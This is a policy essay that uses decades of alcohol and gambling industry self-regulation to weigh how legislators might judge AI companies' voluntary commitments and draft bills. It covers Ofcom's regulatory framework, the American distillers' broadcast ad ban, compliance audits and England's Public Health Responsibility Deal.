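# What alcohol and gambling self-regulation shows about judging AI companies' policy proposals

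## Self-regulation, lobbying and the comparison with AI companies

Self-regulation means that an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules, usually through a trade body. Alcohol and gambling companies have done this for decades, while also funding research and advising governments on how to regulate them. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI companies, or AI labs) now do much the same. They publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangers they test their models for and what they do when they find them. They also make commitments to governments and circulate draft legislation.

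An AI company that sends a legislator a policy proposal probably knows more about the technology than anyone on the legislator's staff, and the proposal may well be good. But the company also stands to gain or lose a great deal from the rules, and a weak measure proposed early can replace a stronger one under discussion. Rejecting everything companies send would waste their expertise, and accepting it on trust would let them write their own rules, so the weight a proposal deserves has to depend on its terms and on what it would change. Alcohol and gambling are useful comparisons because both industries have a long record of similar offers, and the results of some have been measured.

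### Who writes, monitors and enforces the rules

*Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) explains how Ofcom, the British communications regulator, would choose among four options. The first is to have no rules, which is enough when markets deliver what the public needs. Under self-regulation, companies collectively run a scheme without formal oversight or any specific legal power behind it. The rules are usually a voluntary code, which a company can leave without legal penalty. Under co-regulation, industry and a public authority divide the work, and the authority typically keeps a "backstop", a legal power to step in if the scheme fails. Under statutory regulation, the law or a regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them.

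British advertising has examples of each. In *Self regulation and co regulation*, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry set up and pays for, explains its own role.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who monitors | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation (non-broadcast ads) | The advertising industry | The ASA, by investigating complaints | The ASA, which can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards |
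| Co-regulation (TV and radio ads since November 2004) | An industry committee, with Ofcom's approval for major changes | The ASA, under contract from Ofcom | The ASA, which can refer broadcasters to Ofcom |
| Statutory regulation (TV and radio ads before November 2004) | Parliament, government or the regulator | Ofcom | Ofcom |

The rows overlap. Trading Standards officers enforce consumer law, so even the "self-regulated" advertisements are subject to some law. A single product can also fall under several arrangements. According to *Alcohol marketing*, by the charity Alcohol Change UK, the usual split between broadcast and other advertising applies to alcohol, but the Portman Group, a body funded by twelve alcohol companies, covers packaging and labelling.

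Ofcom preferred to describe regulation as a continuum and found that pure self-regulation was rare. Most of the self-regulatory schemes it studied arose at least partly because companies saw a threat of legislation. Ofcom had a statutory duty to promote effective self-regulation, so it was not hostile to the idea. If companies offer a voluntary code because they fear a law, and the code persuades legislators to drop that law, the companies may lose their reason to keep the code.

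Ofcom judged whether self-regulation was likely to work by looking at companies' incentives. Its staff would ask whether companies had a collective interest in solving the problem, beyond a publicly stated intention, and whether their likely solution would match what the public needed. They would also ask whether individual firms could gain by staying out or by free-riding on others' compliance, and whether the industry could set clear objectives. Two of its success stories were the Internet Watch Foundation, which handles reports of child abuse images and their removal, and a code under which mobile operators restricted young people's access to unsuitable content. Serving the public interest didn't greatly reduce the companies' sales in either case. Self-regulation is much harder for a brewer whose government wants people to drink less, because the public benefit depends on the brewer selling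 less.

Ofcom made the same point a few years later in a note for the Leveson inquiry into the British press, reprinted in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013). In Ofcom's view, self-regulation is unlikely to work once the public interest and the companies' interests diverge. Co-regulation can struggle too, though usually less, because the backstop body can force the participants to find a solution or face a sanction. Where the interests clearly diverge, statutory regulation usually works best.

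Rapid technological change makes it harder to decide how much to rely on self-regulation. Industry respondents to the Ofcom consultation argued that such change called for more self-regulation, which can adapt quickly and draw on the industry's expertise. Consumer groups argued that the same change was a reason for the regulator to keep its backstop powers in nearly every case. Ofcom declined to endorse either position as a general rule. Both arguments apply almost unchanged to AI.

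### What public health research adds

Ofcom's questions concern schemes, so they leave out most of what a company does before a scheme exists, when officials are still deciding whether there is a problem. Public health researchers have studied that earlier stage closely in their work on the "commercial determinants of health". Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, define these as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity". The definition is deliberately neutral, since companies also make medicines and food. The field began with tobacco, alcohol and chronic disease, and *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* describes how it has since expanded to gambling, social media, fossil fuels and firearms.

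A position statement from Britain's Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH), *Commercial Determinants of Health* (2026), links tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels to about 19 million deaths a year, 34% of the world total. That count excludes gambling, but *Institutional investment in addictive industries* connects gambling with suicidality and high rates of debt. Gilmore and colleagues say such harms persist partly because of externalities, costs that fall on people who had no say in them. A company that does not pay for the damage it causes can sell more cheaply and earn more. It can then spend some of that money on shaping the rules, while the governments and individuals who bear the costs have less to spend on changing them.

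Companies' efforts to shape rules are called corporate political activity, which covers lobbying, litigation, research funding and offers of voluntary measures. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, built the fullest model of it across industries. They reviewed 35 studies, 11 of which proposed an original framework, interviewed seven users of existing frameworks, and tested their draft in workshops and on case studies of tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling. Their model separates how companies frame an issue from what they do about it.

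Ulucanlar and colleagues describe a pattern in how companies frame the people involved, the problem and the solution. Companies present themselves as responsible and expert partners, and their critics as misguided or as agents of a "nanny state". The companies attribute harm to a minority of irresponsible users, so they argue for educating those users and for self-regulation. They say that laws covering everybody are unnecessary or will backfire. Gambling companies, for instance, warn that restrictions will drive customers to illegal offshore sites.

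In *The illusion of righteousness*, Yoon and Lam (2013) analysed 281 documents about the social responsibility work of the alcohol companies Pernod Ricard, SABMiller and AB InBev, and of an industry-sponsored policy centre. SABMiller's website described drinking as a "matter of individual judgment and accountability". Many drinkers would agree, but a legislator who starts from this view will find it more natural to fund an awareness campaign than to look at prices or advertising.

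For the other half of the model, Ulucanlar and colleagues group companies' actions into six strategies:

- gaining access to policymakers and influencing their decisions
- using the law to obstruct policies
- manufacturing the appearance of public support
- shaping evidence so as to create doubt
- displacing public health measures with the industry's own
- managing reputations

Several tactics on the longer list matter for AI. Companies may offer to draft policy. They may also seek preemption, in which a mild law at a higher level of government prevents stricter laws below it; in the United States, this means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies may pursue regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or policy substitution, where they offer a weaker or voluntary measure in place of a stronger one under discussion.

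AB InBev was unusually frank about using self-regulation as a substitute for government regulation. Its website said that by adhering to its voluntary marketing code "we protect our business from future regulatory restrictions". This is strong evidence of motive because it is the company's own account, but it does not show that the code prevented any particular law or that the code was useless. Yoon and Lam did find reasons to doubt the monitoring. Internal committees checked compliance at AB InBev and Pernod Ricard, and SABMiller used two private consulting firms.

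The model has several limits. Only two of the studies behind it dealt with gambling. Ulucanlar and colleagues did not exclude studies for poor quality, and they worked from other scholars' interpretations of what companies had done. They also call corporate political activity a corruption of democracy, and part of their funding came from a programme that campaigns against the tobacco industry.

The model has a deeper limitation that better data would not fix. It classifies arguments and actions without establishing whether the arguments are true. A claim that a tax will increase smuggling counts as framing whether or not smuggling would rise. A company's statement that it supports a proposed policy is also classified, as posing as a champion of public health. Fighting a bill, endorsing it and drafting it therefore all count as corporate political activity. The model is useful for knowing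 what to look out for, but deciding whether a particular bill deserves a vote requires tests of the bill itself.

In one of the review's cases, road safety, the alcohol industry took an active part and backed measures with little effect on sales, such as education campaigns, according to Ulucanlar and colleagues. It did not predict disaster from government action, as tobacco companies tend to. If that pattern is general, a company's support for a measure is weak evidence that the measure is strong, unless the measure would have some downside for the company.

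The categories also fit at least one technology industry. Leão (2025), in *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*, applies them to social media and traces Meta's changes of position. After years of lobbying against regulation, Meta asked for more rules on political advertising in early 2020. It hired outside fact-checkers and added warnings to posts in 2020 and 2021, then announced in 2025 that it would end the fact-checking. Leão interprets these changes as adaptation to the political climate. That is plausible, but the paper is a short commentary, and Leão notes that nobody has yet studied this systematically.

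### Why alcohol and gambling, and not tobacco

Critics of AI companies more often compare them to tobacco companies than to alcohol or gambling companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares the technology industry's funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and describes a "deny and delay" playbook also used in disputes over acid rain and climate change. It reports that one article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Undisclosed interests are a fair concern, and the tobacco industry's record is a reasonable guide to them.

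It is a much poorer guide to what a legislator should do with a company's proposal, because the world's tobacco treaty has largely answered that question in advance. Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO), requires its parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in the words that WHO guidelines quote. The parties adopted those guidelines in November 2008, as WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* records. They rest on the premise, which Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* summarises, that the industry's interests and those of public health are in irreconcilable conflict. Anyone who accepts that premise has little reason to study the terms of a tobacco company's draft bill. (The companies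 have not given up. Ulucanlar and colleagues report that they now work increasingly through third parties.)

Alcohol and gambling companies face no such treaty. Yoon and Lam called for one on alcohol, and noted that governments were meanwhile inviting alcohol companies into partnerships such as the UK's Public Health Responsibility Deal and the European Alcohol and Health Forum. Officials have therefore had to assess these industries' offers themselves, as legislators now do with offers from AI companies.

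Social acceptance, more than legality, sets the alcohol and gambling industries apart from tobacco, since cigarettes are legal too. Hardly anyone now disputes that smoking harms ordinary smokers, whereas alcohol and gambling companies argue that their products do harm only through misuse. This argument serves the companies' interests, but governments that license pubs and betting shops act as if it had some merit. AI companies are at least as widely accepted, and their products have uses in science and medicine that drinking and gambling can't match, which is one of several objections to the comparison.

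Some public health bodies want to end the partnerships. ADPH maintains that voluntary agreements have failed to benefit public health, and that companies with harmful products should not be legitimate partners in policymaking at any level of government. Its call for change suggests that these companies still take part in policymaking.

### American AI law in December 2026

AI companies also take part in policymaking, and in the United States much of the law is still unwritten. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model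 Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) judged the result to be licensing in practice. This is hard for outsiders to check because the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, *The Information*, November 2026). State laws also apply, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer*, December 2026) reported that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. A company that offers Congress a voluntary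 commitment or its own draft bill is therefore competing with these proposals, and policy substitution is a real possibility.

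## American alcohol advertising codes and the broadcast ban that ended in 1996

American distillers kept advertisements for spirits off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. They ended this ban in November 1996 and have since relied on a code that limits where they may advertise and what their advertisements may show. Brewers and winemakers have their own codes. Researchers have checked many advertisements against these codes, so legislators can compare the compliance the industry reports with what outsiders found.

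### Why the distillers dropped the ban

Nobody seems to have written down why the ban began. Elizabeth Board of the distillers' trade body, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), gave her explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* (1996). She said the distillers, who had just got their licences back after Prohibition, stayed off the radio to placate their opponents. When television arrived, they treated it as "radio with pictures". Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and never offered a similar ban.

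The distillers came to think that this difference was costing them money. Thomas Hemphill reported in the policy magazine *Regulation* (1998) that spirits fell from 44% to 29% of the American alcohol market between 1970 and 1995, while beer rose from 45% to 59%. The ban may not have caused much of this. Trade analysts pointed to healthier lifestyles, concern about drink-driving laws and a general move away from strong drinks. But in the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memorandum setting out a plan to abandon the ban. Their marketing staff had evidence that television advertising had increased sales of products as different as cameras and nicotine patches. The executives decided to start advertising on cable and local stations without announcing that they were abandoning the ban.

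Seagram showed a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on cable during an equestrian event in March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Air Liquor Commercial* (1996). In June it ran the commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. On 7 November the DISCUS policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the ban for everyone.

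One of Ofcom's questions about any self-regulatory scheme was whether individual firms could gain by staying out. The distillers' main competitors, the brewers, had never joined the broadcast ban, so the distillers as a group could lose customers to them even if every distiller kept the promise. Once a large distiller began advertising on air, the others had little to gain by staying off it.

The Supreme Court made the decision safer on 13 May 1996, when it struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island*. Hemphill concluded that a law against all liquor commercials on radio and television would probably fail too, and he called the ruling a major stimulus for the November vote. But the ruling can't explain what Seagram did, because the memorandum and the first cable broadcast both came before it.

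### How broadcasters kept part of the ban alive

The political reaction was fierce but produced very little law. President Clinton told the distillers to "get back on the ban", and the Republican leader in the Senate agreed. Representative Joseph Kennedy had already introduced a bill to write the ban into law, but it did not pass. In July 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, split two to two on whether to open an inquiry. The two commissioners who opposed it doubted that the commission had jurisdiction.

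Broadcasters did more to limit the advertisements. ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would refuse liquor commercials, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. Seagram's staff had foreseen this because they expected stations to worry that a fight over whisky would lead to restrictions on beer too. Brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995.

In December 2001, NBC broke with the other networks by agreeing to air liquor advertising under a deal with the British company Diageo. For four months it would run only "socially responsible" messages from liquor brands, and then ordinary commercials, with a responsibility message in every fifth slot. All would air after 9 p.m. Eastern time or in late-night programming. According to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (2002), NBC dropped the plan three months later, after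 the House and Senate commerce committees asked it to reconsider or risk having to explain its policy at hearings. It had not yet aired any ordinary spirits commercials under the deal.

The national networks, at least, kept the ban after the distillers stopped supporting it. Congress never passed a law, and a broad one probably would not have survived in court. The prospect of an unpleasant hearing was enough to keep the ban in place, because the company facing it earned far more from beer ads than it stood to earn from vodka ads.

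The ban also had strengths as a voluntary rule. It restricted distillers more than any federal law did, and anyone with a television could see a breach. It lasted 48 years on television, longer than many statutes. It failed because distillers faced competition from companies it didn't cover, which better monitoring would not have fixed. A company can make a promise sincerely and still abandon it because a rival never made the same promise. AI companies' promises carry this risk too (in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause).

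### The audience rule

After 1996 distillers could advertise on any station that would accept their ads, and the main protection for young people was a limit on the share of the audience under 21. Under the current version, described in Advertising Law Updates' *DISCUS Raises Adult Demographic Placement Standard to 73.8%*, distillers should advertise only where they can reasonably expect at least 73.8% of the audience to be 21 or older, the legal age for buying alcohol.

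The rule limits the proportion of viewers who may be under 21 to 26.2%, but it doesn't limit their number. A distiller can therefore comply while advertising on a programme with 10 million viewers, even if 2.62 million of them are too young to buy the product. An advertisement on a programme with 500,000 viewers would break the rule if 150,000 of them were under 21, because that is 30% of the audience.

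DISCUS took its 73.8% threshold from the 2020 census, where it was the share of Americans aged 21 or older. A programme whose audience had the same age mix as the whole population would therefore just pass, so the rule stops a distiller from advertising only where people under 21 are over-represented. This keeps vodka advertisements out of children's television and teenage magazines, but most distillers would have little reason to advertise there anyway. A company that bought time on programmes with ordinary adult audiences would comply even if it had never heard of the code.

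The threshold has risen several times, but only the first increase clearly made the rule stricter. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive advertising, found that the earlier 50% standard had let advertisements reach a substantial youth audience (FTC, 2003). The distillers moved to 70% that October. The Beer Institute, the brewers' trade body, later went from 70% to 71.6% because the adult share of the population had risen by the same amount (Beer Institute, 2011), and then to 73.6% after the next census (Beer Institute, 2022). These later increases followed an ageing population and did not make the rule stricter relative to the people it covers.

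The audience rule is also looser than it appears for magazines whose readership data leave out young children. When the distillers' review board considered an advertisement for Patrón tequila in *ESPN The Magazine* in 2005, it used data for people aged 12 and over. Those data exclude younger children, who would count against the advertiser, even though the threshold is based on a population that includes them.

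Even this modest rule would have reduced young people's exposure to alcohol advertising if companies had always followed it. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* examined national programmes popular with young people in 25 of the largest American television markets in 2010. Almost a quarter of the alcohol advertisements had local audiences more than 30% underage, above the limit at the time. Removing those advertisements without replacing them would have cut young people's exposure on these programmes by a third. A 15% limit, which the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine had recommended, would have cut it by 54%. Some of these breaches may have been unintentional, because a company that buys national airtime can exceed the limit in one city while meeting it nationally.

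Most of the breaches were on cable, where the networks' refusal did not apply. *Alcohol Advertising Compliance on Cable Television, April-June (Q2) 2017*, from the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, puts underage exposures to non-compliant advertisements at more than 15 billion from 2005 through 2012, 96% of them on cable. The Federal Trade Commission had recommended since 1999 that advertisers keep "no-buy" lists of programmes where their advertisements were likely to break the limit.

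Young people's total exposure to alcohol advertising on television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009, largely because of advertising on cable, particularly by distillers. Exposure could grow even as compliance with the audience limits improved, because a company can place any number of advertisements on programmes that meet those limits.

Online audience limits depend on knowing people's ages. Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, reviewed 14 studies and found that the industry's age checks were largely ineffective. In one American study, researchers using underage YouTube profiles could subscribe to all 16 official alcohol channels they tried. In two British studies, however, Facebook kept underage profiles off the brands' official pages. Most of the 14 studies predate 2018, and platforms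 have changed since.

### What the advertisements show

The codes also restrict content. For example, advertisements should not appeal mainly to people under the legal drinking age or present alcohol as necessary for social success. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) is the broadest review of such rules. It covers 96 publications from many countries, found by searching four databases and the reports of public health bodies. Nineteen of these publications tested advertisements against a specific code, and all nineteen found violations.

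That result sounds worse than it is, because five of the studies used advertisements already suspected of breaking a code. All five reported a violation rate of 100%, which shows that violations exist but not how common they are. Twelve others used a random sample or every advertisement in a given period. Their violation rates ranged from 12.3% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines.

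Alcohol advertisements in American magazines rarely violated the industry's codes. One study found violations in about 4% of advertisements, another in 2.1%, and a third, which compared the United States with Ukraine, found none in the American ones. All three used the DISCUS code and at least one other American code. Noel and colleagues concluded that self-regulation was failing to protect vulnerable people, but they limited their claim about frequent violations to "certain media".

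The television record for beer is much worse, and it also shows how much the verdict depends on who is judging. *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code* (Babor, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) covered all 289 beer advertisements broadcast nationally during the college basketball tournaments of 1999 to 2008. The research team counted 41 as clearly compliant. Fifteen public health professionals rated the other 248 against the code, then rated them again a month later after seeing how the rest of the panel had scored them.

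The panel used both the brewers' 1997 code and the 2006 revision, and the researchers calculated violations in three ways. They also recalculated the results for the 1997 code without the rules that had little bearing on public health, such as the rule that bars in advertisements should look well kept.

| How the researchers counted a violation | 1997 code | 2006 code | 1997 code without the minor rules |
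|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters found a breach of the same guideline | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Most raters found the same specific fault | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| The panel's average score passed a cut-off | 48% | 37% | 35% |

The same advertisements had a violation rate 11 to 18 percentage points lower under the newer code than under the old one. The brewers had deleted a guideline against showing "the act of drinking", which 53% of the advertisements had broken by the first method of counting. Without that guideline and a few other minor ones, the old code gave almost the same results as the new one.

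An earlier paper by Babor, Xuan and Damon had found the same thing on a smaller scale. Its title says that changes to the beer code "reduce the number of content violations" in television advertisements, which a reader could take to mean that the advertisements had improved. But the change was in the rules, and the researchers suggested that the brewers may have made it to head off complaints. According to Babor and colleagues, the 2010 study analysed six advertisements already known to have many violations.

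Deleting the guideline may have been reasonable. Read literally, it banned showing someone swallowing beer, which brewers rarely did. The raters were objecting to people who held open bottles and were plainly about to drink. The researchers treated it as a minor rule. Still, anyone who sees violations of a voluntary code fall needs to check whether the code stayed the same.

Even under the newer code, the panel found violations in 37% to 62% of the advertisements. Some of these violations depend on a generous reading. The second most common kind was claiming that people *cannot* achieve social or other success without beer. Very few commercials claim this, but many imply that beer goes with having friends, and the raters seem to have counted that implication as a violation. A brewer's lawyer would not, and the code is worded so loosely that both could be confident in their reading.

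Noel and Babor (2017), in *Predicting Regulatory Compliance in Beer Advertising on Facebook*, reported the highest violation rate for a recent American sample. They collected the 91 advertisements that Budweiser and Bud Light posted on Facebook within a month of the 2015 Super Bowl and picked 50 at random. Eleven experts, out of 32 invited, judged that 41 of the 50 (82%) broke a code. More than half broke guidelines on linking alcohol with success, and more than half broke guidelines on health benefits. When the researchers averaged the experts' scores instead, the rate was 58%.

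The study was small and covered two beer brands with the same owner around one sporting event. The code was international, the Guiding Principles of the industry-funded International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which major American producers had promoted. The result is a reason to doubt that beer advertising on Facebook followed the industry's own principles in 2015, but it is not direct evidence of whether distillers follow the DISCUS code.

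### Complaints and the claim of 100% compliance

DISCUS gives a very different impression of compliance. Its release *Distilled Spirits Council Issues New Edition of Code of Responsible Advertising*, also carried in Fred Minnick's *DISCUS Issues Revised Code of Responsible Practices* (2025), reports "100 percent compliance by DISCUS members with Code Review Board decisions" over the decades. DISCUS made the same claim nearly twenty years earlier.

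The claim covers only the board's decisions, and the board rules only on advertisements that someone has complained about. It therefore leaves out advertisements that break the code but draw no complaint. It also leaves out any advertisement the board clears, even if a panel of public health experts would have condemned it.

DISCUS's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2006) lists complaints the board received in the second half of 2005 about seven advertisements or promotions. Only two of the seven were run by DISCUS members. One was a Canadian Club event where a poker player had signed autographs for people under 21. The board found a breach, and the company added safeguards. The other was a Captain Morgan commercial, which the board cleared. The 100% compliance rate among members for those six months therefore reflects one company complying with one decision.

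The board upheld three of the five complaints about non-members. Patrón stopped advertising in the magazine concerned. The makers of Tommy Guns Vodka and Ivanabitch Vodka did not respond to the decisions. The board had no power to fine anyone or take an advertisement down, so it could only keep urging them to make changes.

The Captain Morgan decision also shows how narrowly the board could read the code. A member of the public had complained that the commercial linked the rum with social or professional success. The board replied that the slogan, "Got a little Captain in 'em", was about the attitude of Captain Morgan drinkers, not drinking the rum. That reading is defensible, but a panel like Babor's might well have disagreed.

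Complaints about alcohol advertisements are so rare that a perfect record is easy to keep. Noel and Babor reviewed complaint systems in several countries in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* DISCUS received 40 complaints about 52 advertisements between 2008 and 2015 and upheld 27, and companies withdrew 15 advertisements. The Beer Institute received 14 complaints from watchdog groups and individuals between 2006 and 2014 and found one violation. These numbers are tiny compared with the volume of alcohol advertising, and the review found no penalty beyond having to withdraw the advertisement.

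Companies filed about two-thirds of the DISCUS complaints. The Marin Institute, a campaign group now called Alcohol Justice, studied complaints from 2004 to 2007 and found that the board was 12.7 times more likely to uphold one from the industry than one from anyone else. The board was also three times more likely to rule against advertisements from companies without a seat on it. The institute suspected companies of using the system against competitors. That may be right, but companies also know the code better than the public does and probably file stronger complaints. The study could not separate the two explanations.

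In 2004 and 2005, Australian researchers tested a complaint system more directly by submitting complaints about 14 advertisements that an expert panel had already judged to break the rules. The advertising industry's board upheld none of them. This is good evidence that industry boards and outside experts can read the same rules differently, although it comes from one country and depends on the experts having been right.

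Other schemes did better. In Denmark, a campaign network submitted 59 complaints over about five years and won 37 of them. In Ireland, a monitoring body recorded 28 breaches of the television audience limits in 2006 and only one in 2011, although the limits had become stricter in between. In 1998, Canadian reviewers checked 5,200 advertisements before release, required changes to 44% and rejected 12%. Noel and Babor thought that adding checks before release to a complaint system was probably more effective than relying on complaints alone. A campaign can end before the board decides on a complaint.

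DISCUS has made some improvements. It publishes its decisions, and its *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) provides for outside advisers who give an opinion when the board can't reach a majority. It will also report each year on informal inquiries. However, a senior lawyer at the distiller Brown-Forman chairs the board, and the published compliance figure still leaves out advertisements that nobody complained about. A random sample of members' advertisements, judged by people the industry did not choose, would be far more informative.

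### Whether the codes change drinking

These audits measured whether advertisements broke a rule or how many young people saw them, not how much anyone drank. The link from either measure to drinking is plausible but indirect. Noel and colleagues cite research in which each additional advertisement young people saw over four weeks was associated with about 1% more drinking. Observational studies of this kind cannot easily rule out that young people who already drink notice more alcohol advertising.

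*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review, which is a review of existing reviews. The 32 reviews it included contained too little evidence on marketing measures, including self-regulation and government limits on the volume of advertising, to draw any conclusion about their effect on alcohol consumption. The finding therefore doesn't support replacing a voluntary code with a law, and a trade body can't use it to show that its code works.

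American legislators had another reason to tolerate weak codes. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission recommended better self-regulation because restricting alcohol advertising by law raised "significant constitutional issues". Even if the distillers had had no code, Congress might have been unable to impose a strong law.

The evidence was much better for measures that make alcohol harder to buy. Guindon and colleagues found consistent evidence that people drink less where governments set a higher minimum age, shorten selling hours, allow fewer outlets or run the shops themselves. An advertising code can't do any of these things, however well the industry enforces it.

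## England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies, charities and public bodies in England made voluntary pledges to improve public health. It covered alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work, and 753 organisations had joined by January 2015. American distillers and brewers wrote their own advertising codes, but the Department of Health ran the deal with the companies and paid for an independent evaluation. The evaluators examined whether the companies would have done the same things without the deal, which the American audits had not covered.

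Andrew Lansley, the health secretary at the time, wanted the deal to bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, record. The alcohol companies' main pledges were to:

- put unit content, drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning on more than 80% of products by December 2013
- ask for proof of age from customers who looked under 21 (in pubs) or under 25 (in shops)
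- keep poster advertisements at least 100 metres from schools
- go on funding Drinkaware, an alcohol education body
- remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market by December 2015

A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, slightly less than the amount in half a pint of ordinary beer. Only the last pledge set a target for the amount of alcohol sold.

### Who designed the pledges

The deal grew out of a commission that Lansley had convened in 2008, while in opposition. Dave Lewis of the consumer goods company Unilever chaired the commission, and Unilever supplied its premises and secretariat. Hawkins and McCambridge (2019) traced this history in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* and interviewed 26 politicians, civil servants, campaigners and academics. One public health participant told them that government and industry had settled the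 framework of pledges "behind closed doors" before health groups arrived.

Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the whole deal, and 11 of the 15 on the network responsible for alcohol. The figure of 16 dates from September 2013, after several health bodies had left the alcohol network, so the industry's majority may have been smaller when the first pledges were developed. The alcohol network initially had two chairs, one from public health and one from the wine and spirits trade. Henry Ashworth, chief executive of the industry-funded Portman Group, took over as the industry's chair in February 2012.

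Six health organisations took part in the early discussions and then refused to sign: the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association, the British Liver Trust, the British Association for the Study of the Liver, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and Alcohol Concern. They objected that the companies had a conflict of interest, that the measures were weak, and that nobody had made clear what would happen if companies broke their promises.

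That last complaint was about the deal's lack of what Ofcom called a backstop. Parliament's Health Committee noticed the same gap, in a passage that a peer read out in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The committee was unconvinced that the deal would be effective against alcohol abuse, and it expected the department to explain how it would monitor progress and apply "tougher regulation" if necessary.

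Participants told Hawkins and McCambridge that officials would not let them discuss price. This was partly because the health department did not control taxes and the companies involved could not set prices for the whole market. But it excluded the measures with the best evidence from the start. On other subjects, any part of the industry could block a measure that hurt it. For example, some cider makers sold three-litre plastic bottles holding 22 units of alcohol and did not want to print that number on them, so the network could agree on unit labels only for cans of cider.

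Health groups that stayed outside the deal lost regular contact with ministers. One campaigner recalled asking for a separate forum without industry and not getting it until every group like theirs had resigned. Most of the health groups still in the deal, including Cancer Research UK and the Faculty of Public Health, resigned in the summer of 2013, when the government dropped its plan for a minimum unit price for alcohol in England. Only two health organisations remained, both with financial ties to the alcohol industry.

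These accounts come mostly from people who were unhappy with the deal. Hawkins and McCambridge chose not to interview anyone from the industry, and held their interviews in 2018, several years after the events. But the seat counts and the list of resignations don't depend on anyone's memory.

### What companies did because of the deal

Additionality is the part of a company's action that would not have happened without the commitment. To measure it, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the deal. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine could not compare England with a similar country that had no deal, so it worked from the companies' own documents. Each signatory had to publish a plan for carrying out its pledge and then report on progress every spring.

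Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2015), read companies' plans for four of the alcohol pledges, which covered labelling, under-age sales, advertising and the removal of alcohol units. Four researchers independently rated whether the deal had prompted the planned actions, then compared ratings in pairs and asked a third colleague to help settle disagreements. A promise to develop new low-alcohol products by a certain date would count as a result of the deal. If a company had already relabelled some of its bottles and promised to finish, the deal might have prompted the rest. If a company said it had followed the labelling standard since 2007, that did not count as a result of the deal.

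| Researchers' judgement | Activities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The deal clearly prompted it | 49 | 11% |
| The deal may have prompted it | 104 | 24% |
| It had already happened or was under way | 279 | 65% |
| Total | 432 | 100% |

Labelling illustrates why the last group was so large. The industry had agreed with an earlier government in 2007 to put much the same information on its containers, and had largely done so by the time the deal began. Schemes for checking customers' ages were also well established. One business participant interviewed for the wider evaluation guessed that "99%" of the pledges would be things companies were doing anyway.

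The researchers took companies' plans at face value, so a company that presented an old project as new would have got credit for it. The 11% figure is therefore probably too high. The researchers also rechecked a sample of 27 plans that they had judged to add nothing, and in 26 cases the company's later progress report supported the judgement. But they did not recheck the plans they had credited to the deal, and reading plans cannot show whether a company would have dropped an existing scheme if it had not signed.

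A bigger problem is that the count gives every activity the same weight, so cutting the strength of a best-selling lager counts as much as adding a web address to a label. The deal seems to have had the most effect on the pledge to remove units of alcohol, where the researchers judged that it had clearly prompted 36% of the activities and may have prompted another 43%. Few companies signed that pledge, but they included some of the country's largest brewers and supermarkets. The 11% figure is good evidence that most signatories changed little, but much weaker evidence of how much alcohol the deal removed.

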